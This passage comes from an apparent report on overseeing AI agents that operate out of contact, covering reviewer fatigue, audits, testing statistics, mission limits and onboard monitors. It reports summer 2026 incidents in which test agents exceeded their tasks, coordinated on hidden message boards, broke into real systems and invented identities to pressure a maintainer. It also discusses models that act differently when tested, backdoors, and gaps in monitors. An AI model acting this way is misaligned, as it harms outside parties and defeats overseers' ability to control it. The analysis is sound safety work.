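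There is evidence of skill loss, but it is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking long use of automation to lost skills, lower vigilance and weaker critical thinking. They also cite developers who had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays is different from supervising an agent, though, and the brain result may only mean that the tool was doing part of the work. A better study would follow the same overseers for a year or more and plant errors at intervals to see whether they catch fewer over time. The training loop is so far a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as one.

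Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to overseeing agents as they adapted to search engines. First, a search engine gives people a document to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. Second, agents are changing so fast that people may not have time to adapt. The second reason seems stronger, because an overseer who has learned the typical mistakes of one model has to start again when the next model makes different ones.

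It is hard to tell from ordinary usage data who is right. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic staff per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Most of that drop probably reflected well-earned trust, but interventions would also fall if the staff were slowly getting worse at noticing faults.

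### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real companies or people. The testers or their partners ran the machines, kept records of what the agents did, and could shut the tests down.

| Who ran the tests | What the agents did | How long the testers were unaware | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
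| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Nine days | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI stopped the tests a week later |
| Anthropic | Broke into the systems of three organisations | About three months in the earliest case | Anthropic, reviewing old tests | The runs ended by themselves; in one, the model chose to stop |
| AISI | Tried to trick real people into accepting harmful code | Up to three days | AISI's general network monitoring | AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert |

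OpenAI had the most warning. Its technical report describes how agents began leaving one another messages in May on an internal system meant to supply them with software. One team in the company had seen some of this by late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the same internal system to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

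A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage in the internal system, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

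By 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again and set up a new message board. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used it and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that this went beyond their assigned task. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for clues about how the test software would score them. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended the day before, for reasons METR could not establish.

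Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure led to another investigation, which turned up some Hugging Face credentials. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it already had. OpenAI thus discovered, 23 days after the June alert, that its own agents were probably behind the attack, and it stopped the tests that day.

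Most of the control loop was working on 27 June. The sensor had reported the activity, and a command to stop would have reached the agents. The weak step was the responders' judgement. They understood fairly accurately what the agents were doing but apparently took it for a tolerable side effect of the test.

Anthropic did not search its past tests for similar incidents until after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. It began on 23 July and by the end of the next day had found three in its logs, the earliest dating from April. The agents had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular. They treated the real organisations they came across as part of the exercise. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to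 reach the third. One model worked out that its target was real and stopped by itself, but an older model also recognised this, in four separate runs, and carried on. Anthropic accepts that live monitoring would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

AISI noticed fastest, through a safeguard it had not built for this purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of seven models over 122 runs, with internet access deliberately left open. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw unusual traffic leaving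 a test system, and within minutes the testers were reading the agent's transcript. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and believes that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier. It found no resulting harm, but thought that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

These incidents do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because all three organisations had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that the safeguards on their released products would have caught the behaviour. The incidents also did not test attentive oversight, since nobody seems to have been following the agents' work closely as it happened. But the three organisations are among the world's most expert at handling AI agents, and they had better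 access to these agents than most operators will ever have to theirs. If they can overlook an attack for days or months, an ordinary company with an open link and a busy clerk could too.

### Restoring some oversight

Operators can recover some of the oversight they lose to volume and fatigue, for example by asking people for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest defining in advance what an agent may do without approval, and letting it finish a sensible unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. In the example of the 50 agents, a reviewer who saw only one request in 20 would have 72 seconds for each instead of 3.6. But something has to choose the right requests to show the reviewer, and no person would see the other 950 each hour.

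An interface can counter automation bias by making reviewers record their own decision before it shows them the agent's recommendation, or by asking them what assumption their approval rests on. Breaks and shifts help with fatigue. For the slower loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. The clerk, for example, might process the invoices by hand one day a month.

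The most useful of their proposals may be planted errors, because they let an operator measure a reviewer's attention. If the company slips 50 bad invoices into the clerk's queue over a few months and the clerk refuses 40, it can estimate that the clerk catches roughly 80% of errors of that kind. Approval rates alone can't provide that estimate. If the catch rate fell, the company would know to give the clerk a rest or more training before a real error got through.

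All of this takes time, and people usually use agents to save time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which a company could misuse to judge its employees, and that reviewers who know how they are measured may adjust their work to score well. They recommend combining several remedies because they don't expect any single one to be enough.

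Anthropic and AISI had nobody reviewing the runs live, so better-rested reviewers would have made little difference. They needed monitoring of every run as it happened. OpenAI needed that too, along with someone on 27 June who was willing to stop a test on suspicion. All three have since promised closer monitoring. Much of it will have to be automatic because of the volume, so people will spend more time judging alerts and less time watching agents.

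Willison accepts that an automated reviewer is better than asking people to approve each step, but he wants more independent evidence that it can withstand attacks. He would prefer to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm, because today's models are so good at finding ways around barriers.

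## What can be tested and limited before the agent is released?

Developers usually keep fixing an AI system after release, but an operator who has no contact with the agent can't, so the agent has to meet a much higher standard before release.

Before releasing the agent, the operator can gather evidence that it will behave as intended, which safety engineers call assurance. The operator can also limit the mission so that the agent does little harm if that evidence is wrong.

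### What each kind of check can show

In an alignment audit, auditors put the model into staged situations to look for goals or habits that the operator would not want. The auditors may be people or other AI models. One common situation is the honeypot, which gives the model an apparent chance to misbehave unnoticed. For the invoice agent, an auditor might forge a bill and leave an easy way to delete the record of paying it. If the agent pays the bill and deletes the record, the auditor has found a serious problem. But if it does neither, the auditor has learned something about how it handles forged bills and little about how it would behave in other situations.

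Realistic trials test the whole agent, including its tools and memory, on the job it will later do. Ee and colleagues recommend testing cyber agents on close copies of real networks, isolated from the outside world. Long trials can expose failures that a short audit would miss, such as gradual drift away from the task or problems between several agents. But a realistic network is hard to isolate, because much of what makes it realistic is its traffic with the outside world. The isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the public internet from a test.

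Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A simple detector called a probe can learn to recognise a pattern in them that tends to accompany deception, for example. In principle, this could reveal a bad intention that the model never acts on during a test. Ee and colleagues doubt that current methods can do this. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for breaking activations into pieces that people can interpret, does not scale well to the largest models. A probe finds only the kind of pattern its makers trained it to find.

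Protecting the weights and training data helps ensure that the other checks apply to the right model, though it does not show that the model is safe. A thief who copies the weights can search them for weaknesses at leisure, and a saboteur who alters them after testing invalidates the test results. Ee and colleagues cite an estimate that corrupting as little as 0.1% of the training data can significantly change a model's behaviour. A saboteur could corrupt the data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Ee and colleagues recommend vetting the data, recording every change to it, and guarding the weights at the top two levels of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A cryptographic fingerprint can then confirm that the operator releases the same file the testers examined, but it does not help if a saboteur corrupted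 the training data before testing.

### Models that notice the test

Audits and trials are informative only if the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Recent models have considerable evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model answered questions about 746 transcripts (413 from tests and 333 from real use), such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen transcript of real use does. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

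These scores show what models can do when asked. A model might score well and still never consider, while it works, whether it is being tested. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores whether awareness of being in a test shaped a real choice. It apparently did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how those choices changed. The 43% could include both cases where the model refused something it would do for a real user and cases where it took a slightly different route to the same result.

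Experiments disagree on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, open-weight reasoning models behaved much the same on benchmarks whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. In another, such remarks made the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. A third found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that someone was evaluating them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic: when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's thoughts about being tested, it became more likely to misbehave in some honeypots.

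Some of this disagreement may come from treating several abilities as one. A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, although they never mentioned being in a test. This is a good reason to keep alignment tests out of the training data, as Ee and colleagues also recommend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a similar worry about the companies' own results, since outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to game the benchmarks.

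A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that nothing there is real. For an unattended agent, mistaking the real world for a test is more dangerous. Anthropic's models did this when they broke into real companies' systems and treated them as part of the exercise. An agent that spends weeks alone in an unfamiliar network has many opportunities to make this mistake and nobody to ask whether the systems it finds are real.

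Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes get around its ability to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained the model to show it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

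A failed test is therefore still good evidence of a problem, but a pass deserves much less trust when the model is good at spotting tests, and nobody yet knows how much less.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Rare failures would be difficult to rule out even if the model never suspected anything. Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of missions. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the operator sees no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

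(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 trials run without a failure, they support a claim that the agent fails less than once in 100 missions. A claim of less than once in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the operator needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the 1-in-10,000 claim.

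A failure rate of one in 10,000 is not an especially strict target, since an operator who runs 1,000 missions at that rate has almost a 10% chance of at least one failure. If each mission lasts a month, 30,000 full-length trials take 2,500 years of agent time. A developer with 1,000 copies of the test network could finish in two and a half years, but the model would be badly out of date by then. Shorter trials would greatly reduce the testing time, but they can't reveal a failure that takes three weeks to develop.

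The calculation also makes three assumptions that can easily be wrong: that the trials are independent, that they resemble the real mission, and that somebody would notice a failure.

Trials are less independent when testers reuse scenarios. They might run 100 scenarios 300 times each and report 30,000 trials. If the agent does nearly the same thing each time it repeats a scenario, they have learned about as much as from 100 trials, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.01%.

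Evaluation awareness makes trials less representative. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials show how it would behave in the field, so the bound is one in 1,000. The operator can't make this correction in practice, because it doesn't know which 3,000 those were.

A new environment has a similar effect, because a failure rate describes an agent in particular surroundings. An agent with a perfect record on office networks may do badly in a power station. During a long mission, the surroundings also change as other people install software and replace machines.

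The bound assumes that the trials represent the situations the agent will meet, but an adversary can deliberately find and create a situation in which it fails. A backdoor might respond only to a phrase that nobody would use by accident. The agent would then pass all 30,000 trials, and the person who planted the backdoor could still make it fail on the first day. Testers can find some of these weaknesses by attacking the agent, but their results don't show how often it will fail against someone more skilful.

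Even a large search can miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs with internet access. These runs included a fourth break-in, which happened in January. If a search catches only half of all failures, finding none in 30,000 trials is about as strong evidence as finding none in 15,000 with a perfect search.

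Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as these four. Most of the 481 million runs probably had no internet connection, so the models had no opportunity to break into real systems. The overall rate of about one case in 120 million runs therefore probably understates how often they do so when they have the opportunity.

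### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers combine several kinds of evidence into an argument for safety, and none claims to have shown it by counting trials alone. One such argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has now had an outside review. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, points out that the earlier rating was "very low".

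Anthropic's argument is a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm without somebody noticing. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, which nobody has found, is very unlikely. It later argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

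The claim about undiscovered misalignment bears most directly on what testing can establish. It rests on four lines of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic calls the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone, so the stronger conclusion must come from combining them. That is reasonable if the lines are independent. But misalignment that escapes the current assessment might also have escaped the assessments of earlier models, and then two of the four lines would fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

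In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic is right and the risk is low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

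The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has announced closer access for outside evaluators.

The review's verdict of "low" is less reassuring for an agent out of contact. The reviewers relied most on the models' limited capabilities, but Ee and colleagues' agents are by definition capable of long covert operations. Much of the mitigation that Anthropic describes is monitoring and blocking inside its own systems, which would not cover an agent in the field. An assurance case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for such an agent would therefore have to rest mostly on the evidence about the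 model's alignment, which the reviewers found inadequate.

### Limits on the mission

An operator who can't show that the agent will behave can still reduce what it is able to do. For the invoice agent, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | For the invoice agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay bills that match an order, rather than "look after our suppliers" | Mostly the agent's own reading of its instructions |
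| Permissions | An account that can make payments but can't add suppliers | The payment system |
| Budget | At most 200 payments and $50,000 | The bank |
| Place | One server with no route to the company's other machines | The network |
| Targets | A fixed list of suppliers | The bank |
| Duration | Passwords that lapse after two weeks | The login system |

Most limits of this kind have an advantage over testing because they work regardless of why the agent fails. An agent without permission to add suppliers can't add a fraudulent one, whether its training went wrong, it misread an email, or a criminal took control of it.

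Limits also make tests more useful. Testers can cover a good share of the situations that arise when an agent pays 40 known suppliers from one account, but they have little hope of doing so for an agent with a general instruction to manage the company's finances. A limit on losses also reduces the number of trials needed. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000, so if the agent can lose at most $10,000 on a mission, the expected loss is at most $10. An agent that could lose $100,000 would need 30,000 clean trials to reach the same bound on expected loss. Unlike the bound on the failure rate, the limit on losses doesn't depend on the trials being representative.

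### Stated and enforced limits

An operator can state a spending limit in the agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than $10,000", or enforce it outside the agent by having the bank refuse larger payments. A stated limit works only while the agent retains it, interprets it correctly and follows it. Outside enforcement doesn't depend on any of this, though it can fail if someone sets it up badly or the agent finds a way past it.

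In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the testers said the models were isolated but did not enforce the isolation. Telling the models that they had no internet access probably did more harm than saying nothing, because it gave them a reason to think that any company they came across was fictional.

A stated limit can also disappear during a long task. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around an agent periodically replaces the full history with a summary. The summary tends to cover what the agent has done and what remains to be done, but it may easily leave out what the agent must not do and still look like a good summary.

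In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab built FORGE-BENCH, a simulated workplace in which agents do ordinary jobs such as sorting email, issuing refunds or repairing a cloud service. They independently varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether its summary had lost the limits, and whether the software would let it carry out a forbidden action. A permitted way to do the job always remained open, and nobody tried to trick the agent. They tested five models on 16 kinds of job, in 1,800 runs altogether.

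They count a run as loss of control if an unauthorised action takes effect. That is a much lower threshold than being unable to stop the agent, and most such actions would be deviations that an operator could contain, so "violation" is a better word for them here. The first study covered six of the jobs, with 300 runs in each of four conditions:

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
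|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the agent's context | 0% violations | 9.3% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

Pressure mattered less. When the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%.

Ying and colleagues then tested the riskiest combination, with pressure added, on the ten other jobs. Agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the runs with the limits left in place, there were no violations. A final comparison used four of these jobs and 100 runs per condition. Agents with the full history committed no violations, and neither did agents with a summary that kept the limits, so shortening the history did not by itself cause violations. With a summary that omitted the limits, the rate was 87%.

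In one of the jobs, an agent has to get a company's online service working again. It may prepare a return to an earlier version but must wait for the release owner's approval before carrying it out. The summary keeps the goal and the fact that an earlier version is available, but drops the need for approval. The agent then restores the earlier version without waiting for approval, which is sensible when the summary doesn't mention the rule.

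The researchers removed the limits from the summaries on purpose, so these rates show what tends to happen once a limit is gone, not how often agents lose limits in practice. An operator could check how often ordinary summarising software drops a limit by reading the summaries from its own long trials.

The zeros in the left-hand column of the table were guaranteed, because the software offered no forbidden action to take. Ying and colleagues give a statistical upper limit of 1.26% for each of these cells, slightly above the 1% that 3 ÷ n gives because they use a stricter interval. But the assurance comes mainly from the limit enforced by the environment, and if that limit works, the assurance would be just as strong after ten runs.

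The zero for the ten jobs with their limits restored is different, because those agents could have broken the rules and didn't. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 250 clean runs give an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of violations. But the runs paired models with jobs in 50 combinations and repeated each five times, so if the repetitions mostly turned out alike, the bound could be as high as 6%. In 28 of the 300 runs in the first study, agents broke limits they could still see, which is another reason for caution. Ying and colleagues conclude that software should always keep an agent's limits available to it, even when the rest of the history is heavily compressed. This takes little effort and is clearly worth doing, but those 28 runs suggest that it is not enough for actions that would do serious harm.

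### Enforcing limits out of reach

A company can enforce limits on its invoice agent without being in contact with it, because the company, its bank and its network control the agent's surroundings. If the limit is 200 payments, the bank will refuse the 201st whether or not the clerk is at work.

When an agent runs inside someone else's network, its operator can't configure that network to confine it, so any limit on where the agent goes has to be in software that moves with it. Ee and colleagues warn that technical safeguards alone will probably not contain an agent whose purpose is to overcome security measures. The operator can limit the agent more reliably by withholding things such as passwords and tools. Even these limits weaken as agents become more capable, because an agent that can write its own tools and obtain its own money can replace some of what its operator withheld.

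Tight limits also block some legitimate actions, which is a bigger problem when nobody can adjust them. Suppose an approved supplier changes banks while the invoice agent is out of contact. The agent can't pay the new account, because it isn't on the list, and can't ask the clerk to add it, so the bill stays unpaid until someone returns. For most bills, the delay is a nuisance that the operator should accept. If such delays would jeopardize the mission, the operator will want to loosen the limits before release, and will then depend more on tests that can't yet rule out serious failures.

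## What can a monitor that travels with the agent detect?

Operators can't see whether an agent is keeping to its limits once they lose contact with it, but they can send a monitor with it beforehand. This onboard monitor compares the agent's files and behaviour with what the operator approved before release, and restricts or stops the agent if they don't match. Unlike a test before release, it can respond to problems that arise weeks into a mission.

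Ee and colleagues propose a monitor that is itself an AI agent. It would be simpler than the main agent but have higher privileges on the computer, so that it could enforce a shutdown. They want it to detect two kinds of tampering: sabotage, where an adversary makes the agent work badly, and subversion, where an adversary makes it work for somebody else. They admit that their design is weaker than similar arrangements in which a person makes the final check. When the agent is out of contact, nobody can review a doubtful case, so the monitor's decision is final.

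### What the monitor checks

For the invoice agent, the checks might look like this:

| What the monitor checks | What counts as an anomaly | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | A file that no longer matches its fingerprint | A fault that was there before release |
| Memory | A change from outside the agent's normal process | A false entry that the agent wrote itself |
| Computing and network use | Much more activity than the job needs | Wrong payments, which need no more computing than right ones |
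| Actions | A payment above the limit or to an unlisted supplier | Harm from permitted payments |
| Answers to test questions | A clear drop in the score | Behaviour that the questions don't trigger |

The check on code and weights is the most dependable. Before release, the operator runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. During the mission, the monitor recomputes each fingerprint and compares it with the original. An intruder could replace both the file and the original fingerprint, so the operator must also protect the fingerprint, for instance by signing it with a secret key that stays at the office.

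Memory is harder to check because it is supposed to change. Suppose the invoice agent reads a forged email and records in memory that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent made this entry in the normal way, so a fingerprint or signature check would not reveal a problem. Ee and colleagues consider memory especially important to monitor because an agent on a long mission keeps its knowledge and acquired goals there. They worry about tampering and also about the task gradually growing in scope.

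Another proposal is to test the agent at intervals. An unexplained change in performance could be a sign of sabotage, or of an agent deliberately doing worse than it can. But small changes are hard to distinguish from chance. If the agent normally gets 90 of 100 questions right, the standard deviation of its score is three points, so a score of 85 could be due to chance. The monitor would have to ask about 3,600 questions for a drop of one percentage point to equal two standard deviations. The agent might also recognise the test and behave differently until it was over.

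To check actions, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes monitors that compare an agent's planned and observed behaviour, and supervisors that enforce budgets and end tasks that run too long. The response to a failed check can be milder than a shutdown. In the paper's example of an agent that diagnoses equipment faults, a failed check can limit the agent to observing, reducing the load on the equipment or referring the problem to someone else. An agent that is out of contact can't refer the problem to anyone, but the invoice agent's monitor could still block a single payment or withdraw the agent's permission to pay while letting it read bills.

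### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

Engineers have used onboard monitors in machines for decades. In runtime assurance, a safeguard checks a controller's commands while the machine is running and overrides unsafe ones. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller operates the machine until it nears a safety boundary, and then a simple, verified controller takes over.

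Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the boundary with a car heading for a wall. A car that is two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't safe, because it can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to make sure that the car can always still stop:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

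Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor gets a sensor reading ten times a second, so the car travels two metres between readings.

1. The sensors report that the wall is 28 metres away. The previous reading was 30 metres, so this one is plausible.
2. The monitor calculates that the car will be 26 metres away at the next reading. It could still stop then, so the network keeps control.
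3. The next reading is 26 metres. If the monitor waited for another, the car would be 24 metres away and unable to stop.
4. The monitor disconnects the network and switches to a program that only brakes. The car stops one metre from the wall.

A real system would need a larger margin because brakes take a moment to act, the road may be wet, and the network might accelerate the vehicle between readings.

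The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works or why it was driving at the wall, so engineers have to verify only the monitor and the braking program, and they don't have to repeat that work when the network changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. Mathematically proving that such a model is safe is much harder, because the model is so large and because it is difficult to specify exactly what to prove.

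One system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has saved fighter pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio. During the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works* explains that the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path meets the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since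 September 2014.

### Faults that a spacecraft can recognise

Spacecraft are a closer comparison for an agent out of contact, because they have no pilot and help from Earth may arrive too late. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how probes built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory protect themselves. A monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage, with a threshold. If the measurement stays beyond the threshold long enough to rule out a brief disturbance, the monitor triggers a response that engineers prepared in advance.

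The Cassini probe, which orbited Saturn, had three generators. If one short-circuited, the voltage fell and the main computer, which ran the software that normally handled emergencies, could lose power. The power system therefore had its own protection, which isolated all three generators, turned off everything inessential, restored the voltage and switched the computer back on. The computer then reconnected the two working generators and put the probe into safe mode, a stable low-power state in which it could wait for instructions.

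The Parker Solar Probe, which has to survive close passes by the Sun without contact with Earth, enters one of three safe modes when it detects any of nine critical faults. These include overheating, a low battery and sunlight reaching parts that the heat shield should shade. Engineers knew to look for all nine and could measure them.

Morgan explains that designers usually assume only one fault happens at a time, and usually don't have to protect against design errors, operator mistakes or sabotage. The failure analysis used for Parker has a similar gap because it examines one item at a time and so misses failures that happen in combination (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019, *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems*). NASA also accepts in its software engineering handbook that some catastrophic faults cannot be detected or isolated in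 time.

These exclusions are reasonable for a probe far from any adversary, but they leave out the main dangers for an AI agent. Misalignment is much like a design error, and capture is a form of sabotage. An intruder also has no reason to cause only one fault at a time.

### Why an agent's conduct is harder to measure

A few of the harms an agent can cause are easy to measure. Suppose an agent that pays invoices is allowed to make payments of up to $10,000 each from an account that holds $100,000, and the company needs $80,000 on Friday for wages. The agent has three genuine bills of $9,000 each. Every payment is within the limit, but all three would leave only $73,000. A monitor that checks whether each payment would leave at least $80,000 would allow two payments and block the third.

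A monitor that travels with an agent can check whether the company will still be able to pay its staff after the agent's next step. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same idea to self-driving vehicles by checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. According to the paper, most runtime safeguards check for more immediate dangers, such as collisions. A monitor of this kind can catch individually harmless steps that add up to harm, provided that someone has identified the right total to track.

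Often there is no such total, and each step looks harmless, as Claude's requests did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Burak Oktenli warns of the same problem on the battlefield in a commentary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. An agent that reads contracts, compares prices and writes to a supplier might be negotiating a discount or giving away confidential terms. The monitor has to interpret the email and judge what the company would want, and no sensor measures either.

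A slow change of goal is also difficult to detect. Suppose the invoice agent starts by accepting bills up to 1% higher than the order, and its tolerance rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. After 50 days, it accepts bills up to 6% higher. A monitor that compares each day with the day before would detect almost no change. Comparing each day with the day of release would reveal the drift, but would also flag sensible adjustments, such as accepting a new delivery charge. The operator could fix the tolerance at 1% in advance, but only if they had anticipated this particular kind of drift.

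*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) argues that no single check could catch every possible failure of an agent, even in principle, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In the paper's example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms. Before it sets out, a check can establish whether its plan matches the request and the home's rules. The check needs up-to-date information about the home to detect that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and it can detect that the robot is moving too fast only while the robot is moving.

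Bensalem and colleagues propose a separate check at each of the three stages. If each stage is safe with a probability of at least 99%, all three are safe with a probability of at least 97%, even if the failures are related, because the chances of failure add up to at most 3%. But to reach 99% for the first stage, someone has to turn the user's informal intention into something a program can check, which they list as an open problem. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) also lists as an open question how to adapt methods such as Simplex to agents built on language models.

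To judge questions of meaning, the monitor will probably need its own language model, and its verdicts will sometimes be wrong. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a way to vet AI agents' changes to cloud computing systems, explains that software can strictly enforce the rule that no change goes ahead without approval, but that the approval is right only with some probability.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful if it stops the agent at the first violation it detects. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful actions, and its mistakes are independent. If an agent attempts ten harmful actions and the monitor blocks only those it detects, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. If the monitor instead shuts the agent down after the first catch, the agent has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of completing all ten. The monitor helps much less against a single irreversible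 action, which has a 10% chance of succeeding. It also does worse if its mistakes are related, since a monitor that misses one harmful action may miss nine more like it.

### When the monitor fails with the agent

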